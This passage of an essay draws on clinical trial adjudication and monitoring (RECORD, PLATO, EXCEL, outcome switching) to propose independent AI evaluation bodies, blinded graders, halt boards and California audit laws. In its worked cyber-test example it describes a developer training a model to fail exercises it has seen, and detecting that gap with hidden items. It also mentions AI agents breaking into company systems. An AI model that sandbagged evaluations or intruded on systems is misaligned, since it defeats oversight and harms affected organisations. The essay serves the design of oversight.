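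Central readings of cancer scans often agree with local ones too. *Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes* reports that in a double-blind stomach cancer trial, the two readings disagreed for only 8 of 147 patients and gave almost identical treatment effects. *Survival Assessment by Central Review vs. Local Investigator in Metastatic Melanoma* pooled 12 trials with 4,915 patients and found that the choice of reader rarely changed a trial's conclusion.

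To see why so many corrections can make so little difference, suppose a drug trial has two groups of equal size, with 100 heart attacks in the control group and 80 in the group given the drug.

| What the doctors do | Heart attacks recorded on the drug | Heart attacks recorded on placebo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count correctly | 80 | 100 | 0.80 |
| Miss 10% in both groups | 72 | 90 | 0.80 |
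| Wrongly add 20 in each group | 100 | 120 | 0.83 |
| Miss 10% in the drug group only | 72 | 100 | 0.72 |

Doctors who don't know which treatment each patient received will usually make similar errors in both groups, which leaves the comparison unchanged or makes the drug look slightly worse. If they do know, they may judge unclear cases in favor of a drug they believe in, which exaggerates its effect.

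Some studies have found that unblinded doctors exaggerate treatment effects. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* cites reviews that compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trials. In those reviews, unblinded assessors overestimated treatment effects by 27% to 36%. The reviews covered many kinds of outcome, and the results for cancer are less consistent. One analysis of 33 early cancer trials found that local doctors overestimated tumor response by 17.5%, but two other analyses found no overestimate.

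Committees can also make a trial less accurate. If they demand complete records before confirming an event, they will reject some real ones. Such rejections may have mattered in PARAGON-HF, a heart failure trial. Its result was borderline after adjudication but would have favored the drug if the analysis had used the site doctors' reports, according to *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials*.

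### RECORD: a second committee counts again

In 2007, an analysis of many short trials suggested that rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, caused heart attacks. The company's trial, RECORD, found no significant increase. But patients and doctors in RECORD knew who was taking the drug, and the FDA's advisers questioned how the trial had handled possible heart attacks. MDedge reported that the FDA restricted the drug in 2010 and said it could not rely on RECORD.

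The agency required GlaxoSmithKline to commission a new review from the Duke Clinical Research Institute, an academic research organization. *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) describes how Duke's staff searched the original data by computer and by hand. They found 2,911 suspected deaths, heart attacks and strokes, removed 701 that were duplicates or clearly not events, and sent the rest to blinded physicians.

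Duke counted 184 deaths from cardiovascular or unknown causes, compared with 131 in the original analysis. Much of the increase came from deaths with little documentation. The rosiglitazone group gained 28 deaths and the comparison group gained 25, so the difference between them hardly changed. The hazard ratio for cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke (roughly, the risk on rosiglitazone divided by the risk on the other drugs) went from 0.93 to 0.95. The FDA then lifted most of the restrictions, according to Pink Sheet's *Avandia Committee Gives Split Vote To Drug, But FDA Clear Winner*.

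The second count is good evidence that the first committee had not distorted the result, but weaker evidence that the drug was safe. The estimate for heart attacks alone was compatible with anything from a 20% reduction to a 59% increase, and the physicians had enough information to classify only 45.5% of the deaths. They also could not count heart attacks that nobody had recorded. Central review has this weakness in any unblinded trial, because doctors who know which treatment a patient is getting still decide which tests to order and what to write down.

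### PLATO: did the committee favor one drug?

In PLATO, a trial with 18,624 patients, AstraZeneca compared its drug ticagrelor with clopidogrel, an older drug that also prevents blood clots. Over a year, 9.8% of patients on ticagrelor had a heart attack or stroke, or died from vascular causes, against 11.7% on clopidogrel.

*Doubts over landmark heart drug trial* (Doshi, 2024), an investigation for The BMJ, cites FDA records showing that site doctors reported heart attacks in 504 patients on ticagrelor and 548 on clopidogrel. After adjudication, the ticagrelor count was still 504, but the clopidogrel count had risen to 593. Doshi also found 20 decisions about deaths on which the committee had a major disagreement that it never resolved, and 17 of these patients had taken clopidogrel. If each case were equally likely to come from either group, a split this uneven would happen about once in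 400 times. This raises the possibility that some reviewers knew which drug patients had taken. But a search for odd patterns in more than 10,000 reviewed events would probably find a few by chance.

The trial's own account of the heart attacks has different numbers. *Ticagrelor effects on myocardial infarction and the impact of event adjudication* reports that sites recorded 580 heart attacks on ticagrelor and 618 on clopidogrel, while the committee counted 610 and 689. The committee found more partly because it also reviewed patients whose blood tests suggested a heart attack. On these figures, it added events to both groups, but more to clopidogrel. The two accounts may conflict partly because they counted different things, since only 504 and 593 of the committee's heart attacks contributed to the trial's main endpoint.

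Even on the investigators' figures, adjudication made the result for heart attacks look more certain. The estimated reduction was 12% based on the site reports, just short of statistical significance, and 16% based on the committee's decisions.

In *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results*, Serebruany, Ziai and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that adjudication inflated the benefit enough to win approval. They found that the committee and the sites disagreed on 211 of the 1,878 events in the main endpoint, and that 139 of these decisions favored ticagrelor. That imbalance deserves an explanation, but some of their statistics cannot be right, including a confidence interval for heart attacks (2.79 to 43.94) that excludes its own estimate (2.31). Serebruany had also sued AstraZeneca as a whistleblower in 2012.

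The US Justice Department investigated and closed the case in 2014, later telling The BMJ that the allegations "lacked sufficient merit". PLATO's leaders said the decision should remove any remaining doubts about the trial. Two Swedish researchers defended the drug's effectiveness in ordinary care in a January 2025 reply, announced in Uppsala University's *Natural experimental evidence supports the real-world effectiveness of ticagrelor* (2025). Their reply does not settle the dispute about the committee, because ticagrelor could work well in practice even if PLATO exaggerated its advantage. A new blinded review of the original files, like the one in RECORD, would be a better test.

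### EXCEL: two definitions, opposite answers

The dispute over the EXCEL trial is about how its committee defined a heart attack, rather than how it classified events, as in PLATO. EXCEL compared stents with bypass surgery in 1,905 patients with a narrowing in the heart's left main artery. Abbott, which makes the stent, paid for the trial. Both procedures can damage heart muscle, so the investigators had to decide how much damage counted as a heart attack.

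EXCEL's protocol required a large rise in CK-MB, an enzyme that damaged heart muscle releases, with the same threshold for both procedures. The Third Universal Definition, a widely used alternative, accepts a smaller rise but also requires other evidence, such as a change in the heart tracing. *Implications of Alternative Definitions of Peri-Procedural Myocardial Infarction After Coronary Revascularization* (Gregson, Stone and colleagues, 2020) applied both definitions to EXCEL.

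| Definition | Heart attacks from stenting | Heart attacks from surgery |
|---|---|---|
| EXCEL's protocol | 3.6% | 6.1% |
| Universal definition | 4.0% | 2.2% |

The choice of heart attack definition also affected the main result. Under the protocol's definition, similar shares of patients in the two groups died or had a heart attack or stroke. Patients with stents did worse under the universal definition, according to Cardiovascular News' *EXCEL analysis supports protocol definition of procedural myocardial infarction*.

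According to MDedge, critics objected that the investigators had planned to report the universal definition as a secondary endpoint but left it out of both the three-year and five-year papers. David Taggart, who chaired the trial's surgical committee, also claimed that the investigators had changed the main definition halfway through.

EXCEL leadership (2019) replied that the definition had never changed, that surgeons and cardiologists had agreed on it unanimously, and that Taggart had since withdrawn the claim. They preferred it partly because chest pain and heart tracings are hard to interpret after surgery, so a definition that relies on them could miss heart attacks in the surgical group. They had not reported results under the universal definition because most patients lacked the troponin tests it required, and they considered CK-MB an unsound substitute. The 2020 analysis did substitute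 CK-MB, which suggests the investigators could have published a rough answer earlier, with a warning.

Some evidence also supports the investigators' choice. Heart attacks that met the protocol's definition predicted later cardiovascular death about equally well after stents and after surgery. Those that met the universal definition predicted it strongly after surgery but not clearly after stents. The protocol's definition therefore allows a fairer comparison, although the investigators could not have known this from EXCEL's own data when they chose it.

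Total deaths do not depend on either definition. After five years, the death rate was 3.1 percentage points higher with stents (confidence interval 0.2 to 6.1). The adjudication committee attributed most of the excess to cancer and infections. The investigators concluded that the excess was probably due to chance and cited a pooled analysis of four trials that found no significant difference. In the *2022 joint ESC/EACTS review of the 2018 guideline recommendations*, a European task force later gave surgery a stronger recommendation than stents for many of these patients, but noted that the four trials together could rule out only large differences in mortality.

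### Stopping researchers from changing the endpoint

Adjudication does not stop outcome switching, in which researchers choose a new main endpoint after seeing the results. This can make a useless drug look effective. If a trial of such a drug measures 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one reaches the usual 5% level of significance is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial and its main outcome in a public database before enrolling patients, to make switching easier to detect. *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) compared the registered and published outcomes of 216 cancer drug trials. It found a switch in 39 (18%), about half of them minor, such as a rewording. In 11 of the 39, the trial's researchers had replaced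 a clinical endpoint with a surrogate.

The rate was 14% among trials that registered before enrolling patients and 24% among those that registered late, a difference that could be due to chance. Switching was less common in company-funded trials (11 of 112) than in nonprofit ones (9 of 41). Companies may plan their trials more carefully, or they may leave more of their unsuccessful trials unpublished.

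Medical researchers also sometimes change the measures by which their work is judged. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, a review of earlier studies, found a median discrepancy rate of 31%. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* found that trials that changed their main outcome tended to report larger effects. Registration lets outsiders detect such changes, but only if someone compares the registered outcomes with the published ones.

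### Which body could have caught the antiarrhythmic failure?

An adjudication committee could not have caught the problem in the trials that led to approval. It would have reviewed the heart recordings and confirmed that encainide suppressed premature beats. Adjudication checks whether researchers counted an event correctly, so it cannot show that they chose the right event to count. Registering the endpoint in advance would not have helped either, because the companies never switched it.

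A monitoring board caught the danger in CAST, where it could compare deaths on the drugs with deaths on placebo. A board would have had almost no extra deaths to detect in encainide's two-week trial of 125 patients. If about 94 of them took the drug and faced the same extra risk as patients on the drugs in CAST, spread evenly over time, the expected number of extra deaths would have been about 0.2.

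Before approval, only the FDA's advisers could ask whether fewer premature beats meant fewer deaths. They could have recommended a survival trial first, but financial independence alone might not have led them to do so, because belief in premature beats as a surrogate for deaths was so widespread. Advisers also need the chance to say whether a surrogate predicts benefit to patients, and the FDA did not give them that chance when it approved aducanumab on a surrogate.

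## What safeguards could keep AI criteria tied to harm?

For clinical trials, separate groups of outside experts advise on the choice of endpoint, classify events and watch for harm. An AI regulator could divide the work the same way. It would most need the experts who advise on what to measure, because careful grading is of little use when nobody knows whether the score predicts harm.

### Three bodies for AI

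| | Metric panel | Graders | Halt board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical counterpart | FDA advisory committee | Adjudication committee | Data monitoring board |
| Job | Advises on the measure and threshold | Grade test transcripts and classify incidents | Watches for harm and can call for a halt |
| Failure it addresses | The test measures the wrong thing | People with a stake judge unclear cases | Harm appears that the test missed |
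| Members | Specialists in the harm, statisticians, people exposed to the risk | Specialists with no tie to the developer | Statisticians, security staff who respond to attacks, people who depend on the model |
| Access | The model and every relevant test result the developer has | Transcripts without the model's name | Incidents and usage for each named model |
| What it publishes | Its reasons and any dissent, before testing | How often graders disagreed | Its advice, once the regulator has acted |
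| Power | The regulator must follow its advice or explain why not | Their grades are final | The regulator must answer a call for a halt within days |

The panel would only advise, because an accountable government should decide how much risk the public bears. But the panel would have to review any later change to the measure, so that a regulator could not switch measures after its advisers had met, as the FDA did with aducanumab. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, points out that the people an AI system affects are often not the people who use it. For example, a hospital has no say in how developers test models that criminals might use against it, so a panel on cyberattacks should include someone who runs a hospital's computers.

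Drug sponsors usually pay for adjudication and monitoring. For AI, the Ada Lovelace Institute instead recommends that developers pay mandatory fees and that regulators have enough money to hire outside evaluators. If the regulator also assigned the evaluators, a developer could not reward a lenient one with another contract.

Pollution control offers good evidence for making auditors independent of the companies they audit. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors. In an experiment by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues, some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might recheck their readings. They gave far fewer false passes, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered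 most.

### A worked case: help with cyberattacks

Suppose a developer proposes a test to decide whether its new model needs restrictions. The model would attempt 200 hacking exercises, and the restrictions would apply if it solved more than half.

The panel first considers what harm the model could do. The exercises test whether the model can attack a computer system by itself, but the model might do more damage by helping amateurs. The panel therefore asks for a second study, in which amateurs try to break into a copy of a hospital's network. Half of them, chosen at random, can use the model, and the others have only a search engine. The panel also asks for the results of every cyber test the developer has run on the model, so that the developer cannot submit only the favorable ones.

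Before testing begins, the regulator fixes the version of the model, the software around it, the computing budget, the number of attempts and the thresholds. It also requires several runs of each exercise. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Booz Allen's head of AI complained that many evaluations do not measure how much a model's responses vary.

The regulator also has to decide who benefits from uncertainty. Suppose it will restrict the model unless the hospital study rules out a rise of 10 percentage points in the amateurs' success rate. In the study, 10% succeed without the model and 15% with it. With $n$ people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the rise is:

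$$0.05 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{n} + \frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{n}}$$

With 100 people in each group, the interval runs from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 14, so the restrictions apply. With 400 in each group, it runs from a rise of 0.4 points to a rise of 9.6, and the model passes. This rule gives the developer a reason to pay for a large study. If the regulator instead restricted the model only after proof of a 10-point rise, the developer would benefit from a small study, which would be less likely to prove one.

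The developer sees 100 of the hacking exercises, picked at random, and can report errors in them. An outside team keeps the other 100 hidden and checks them for errors that would raise or lower the score. The developer wants a low score on this test, so it might train the model to fail exercises it has seen. If the model solved 30 of the visible exercises and 45 of the hidden ones, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, and the regulator could ignore the results from the visible half.

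Software can check whether the model broke into a system, but people have to judge partial successes, such as finding a weakness but failing to exploit it. Two security specialists read the transcript of each such attempt without knowing which model produced it, and a third settles disagreements. Some graders may still recognize a model by its style. In the hospital study, graders see only what happened on the network, because the amateurs' notes would reveal who had used the model.

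If the model passes, the panel writes down what would be grounds for reconsidering the threshold, such as new software that lets the model solve more than half of the hidden exercises, or more real attacks than expected. Suppose the panel expects an average of two confirmed attacks a year in which the model gave essential help. If that forecast is right, the chance of six or more in a year is about 1.7%, so the panel makes six the trigger. The forecast is partly a guess, but the halt board needs a forecast because it usually has no placebo group to compare with. The board can still call for a halt earlier if a single attack is bad enough.

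### Several measures instead of one

A regulator can rely less on any single test by requiring several, but the result depends on how it combines them. Suppose three tests have independent errors with a standard deviation of one. An unsafe model's true score is one point below the threshold, and a safe model's is one point above.

| Rule | Chance that the unsafe model passes | Chance that the safe model passes |
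|---|---|---|
| Pass one measure, picked at random | 16% | 84% |
| Pass any of the three | 40% | 99.6% |
| Pass at least two | 7% | 93% |
| Pass all three | 0.4% | 60% |

For both models, requiring at least two passes is better than using a single measure. Letting the developer choose which result counts is the same as the "any of the three" rule. Real tests often share errors, which reduces the benefit, so the panel should look for measures that could fail for different reasons. The hacking exercises and the hospital study are a better pair than two sets of hacking exercises.

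### Reasons, expiry dates and exits

For each metric, a regulator could publish the harm the metric stands for, the evidence linking the two, and the known gaps. It could also publish what each developer asked for and how the regulator responded. The FDA's table of surrogate endpoints omits the evidence, and readers of the EU Code's drafts cannot tell which changes companies requested. Publishing this information would help outsiders identify badly chosen metrics, though it would not prevent regulators from choosing them.

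An expiry date on each test would force the regulator to look at the evidence again, because the test would stop counting unless the regulator renewed it. Under California's SB 53, the state's technology department recommends updates to the law every year (Governor of California, 2025), but a recommendation alone does not remove an outdated test. The regulator would also need a strict default, such as requiring full safeguards until it approves a new test, so that developers could not gain by delaying renewal. A one-year expiry period may be too long, since AI benchmarks can go out of date within months.

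The regulator also needs a way to drop a bad test before it expires, like the clause that let the FDA leave its agreement with Amarin on the ANCHOR trial. That exit set Amarin back by years. An AI developer could often run a replacement test within weeks, so a broad exit clause would do less damage. Using the clause would be more disruptive once a model was on sale, because other companies might have built products on the model.

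### Incident reports as a confirmatory trial

Accelerated approval requires a drug company to test later whether its surrogate endpoint predicted a real benefit to patients. The closest equivalent for AI is a duty to report incidents, which California already imposes. Under SB 53, frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*.

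The office will publish anonymized summaries each year from 2027, and the California Legislature exempted the reports themselves from public records requests. This confidentiality may encourage companies to report honestly, but outsiders will not be able to compare a model's test scores with its incidents. The state could make that comparison itself and publish the result.

Incident reports are weaker evidence than a confirmatory trial because they lack a comparison group, as did the manufacturers' records on encainide and flecainide. Regulators would at least need to know how much people use each model. They should also collect reports of near misses, as the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends, because serious harms are too rare for regulators to learn much from them.

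Underreporting is a further problem. Take again the company that reports 16 of its 20 incidents and the one that reports 8 of its 80. A regulator could estimate the missing ones by hiring testers to pose as malicious users, with harmless targets. If each company faced 50 of these planted attacks, the first might detect 40 (80%) and the second 5 (10%). Dividing the reported incidents by these rates gives the true totals:

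$$\frac{16}{0.8} = 20 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{8}{0.1} = 80$$

The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the planted attacks resemble real ones, which might be harder to spot. But the check would give companies a reason to look harder for incidents, because they could no longer appear safe by missing them.

OpenAI published its own plan for reporting incidents in September 2026, after identifying six new ones. The plan would involve outside auditors in complex cases, but like the White House's framework, it is voluntary. Henry Papadatos, director of the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that public transparency should not depend on companies' goodwill.

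### Which of these have worked elsewhere?

| Safeguard | Evidence from other fields | Main doubt for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Metric panel | Mixed, since the FDA's advisers rejected ANCHOR's endpoint but had accepted premature beats | Panels will have little data on outcomes |
| Blinded graders | Fairly good where assessors would otherwise know the treatment | Graders may recognize the model |
| Halt board | Good, since one stopped CAST | There is usually no comparison group |
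| Reviewers whom the regulator assigns and pays | Good, from the Gujarat experiment | There may be too few qualified reviewers |
| Measures fixed in advance | Some, since registration exposes switching if someone checks | Developers update their models often |
| Exit clause | Some, since the FDA used one to drop a weak surrogate | Regulators may hesitate once a model is on sale |
| Required incident data | Mixed, since drug safety reports can reveal rare harms but miss common ones | Companies may not notice or report incidents |
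| Expiry dates and planted attacks | Little that bears directly on safety metrics | Both are essentially untested |

### California's outside audits

California has gone further toward outside review than the US government. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, under which the state will designate "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models. Each applicant must tell the state which benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, according to the law's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

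Even if an evaluator proposes the metric first, the developer still chooses the evaluator. If ten organizations offer ten methods, a developer can hire the one whose method suits its model, which recreates the problem of letting it choose the most favorable of ten metrics. A developer can also hire nobody, because the law does not require an audit.

The organizations that assess AI companies may accept market-rate payment from them, as long as it does not depend on the result. That rules out a bonus for a good report, but a lenient evaluator may still get more work. The state must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Rivals may expose each other's tricks, as Philip Morris did with the Barclay cigarette, but they could also agree on a test that all of them pass. The state must report the groups' findings to the legislature, but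 the law does not require it to record what each company requested.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones from auditing compliance with state law. According to the official summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an early version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. A state agency estimated that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

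After reports of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which moved the deadline for the verification organizations' criteria from January 2028 to May 2027 and the deadline for the registry from January 2029 to December 2027. He also asked for advice on placing evaluators inside AI companies and on widening the definition of a reportable incident to cover loss of control.

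The resulting recommendations, which the Governor of California released on November 18, go much further than SB 813. The state would set baseline standards, require outside testing throughout a model's development and use, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These powers would be close to those of the metric panel and halt board, but would belong to the state. None of this is law yet. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

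### Federal proposals

The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centers to check the US government's classified standards for AI models. Its candidates include MITRE, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final decision on each model.

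Designating the centers as assessors would provide reviewers who can see a secret test. But the centers would depend on the Defense Department, which would make the designations and also includes the NSA, so a center might hesitate to tell the NSA that its standard is wrong. Longer contracts and a right to report disagreements to Congress would help.

A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would instead license outside auditors through the federal testing center. Frontier developers would have to hire an auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations, according to Transformer. The draft stalled because most Democrats thought it would override too many state AI laws.

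### Do evaluators have their own allegiances?

Support for independent evaluators grew quickly in 2026. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favor of standards for the profession. Nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations.

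Evaluators have drawn criticism too. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state legislator behind AB 1405, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing safety groups too close to the leading developers. Critics have singled out people at METR, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, for their ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement in which many people see advanced AI as a threat to human survival. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee recently moved to METR.

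METR replies that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small and that people who have worked for developers are well placed to evaluate models.

A funding rule answers the accusation that developers pay METR, but it cannot remove friendships or shared beliefs. An evaluator close to a developer may be too lenient, while one who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may see danger in an ambiguous result. Blinded grading would limit both biases. A panel could also include members who disagree about how dangerous AI is, provided they accept the same rules for what counts as evidence.

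A strict ban on such ties, past and future, would leave regulators with few experts to choose from. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, lists its contributors' later jobs. One writer has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer works for the California office that receives incident reports. All three finished their work on the report before taking these jobs, and the moves do not show that the report was biased.

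### Costs and shared mistakes

Grading takes a lot of skilled time. If two specialists each spend half an hour per transcript, grading 400 transcripts takes 400 hours, or ten working weeks for one person. A regulator could save time by having people grade only a random sample and the cases where software gives uncertain results. It would still need far more money than the federal testing center's roughly $15 million for 2026. Britain's civil aviation regulator, by comparison, had revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff in 2023.

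Review also takes time, as the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges. The panel can avoid much of the delay by approving a test before any particular model is ready and using it for every model until the test expires. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that high compliance costs could favor large companies. It suggests lighter requirements for smaller developers with fewer users, though a small developer's model could still be dangerous.

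Secrecy makes these safeguards harder to apply. A regulator cannot publish a detailed test of whether an AI model can explain how to build a pathogen, and it can show the test to only a few reviewers, who may all come from the same agencies. It can still publish which harm the test covers, how the reviewers chose the threshold and whether any of them disagreed.

Independent reviewers can also share the field's mistaken beliefs. An AI panel might accept refusal rates because most of the field does, as the FDA's advisers accepted premature beats. A regulator could appoint members from other fields and ask one to argue against each proposed measure. But cardiology had doubters too, and doctors changed their minds only after CAST. A regulator with a limited budget might do better to fund studies like the hospital experiment than to add more review.
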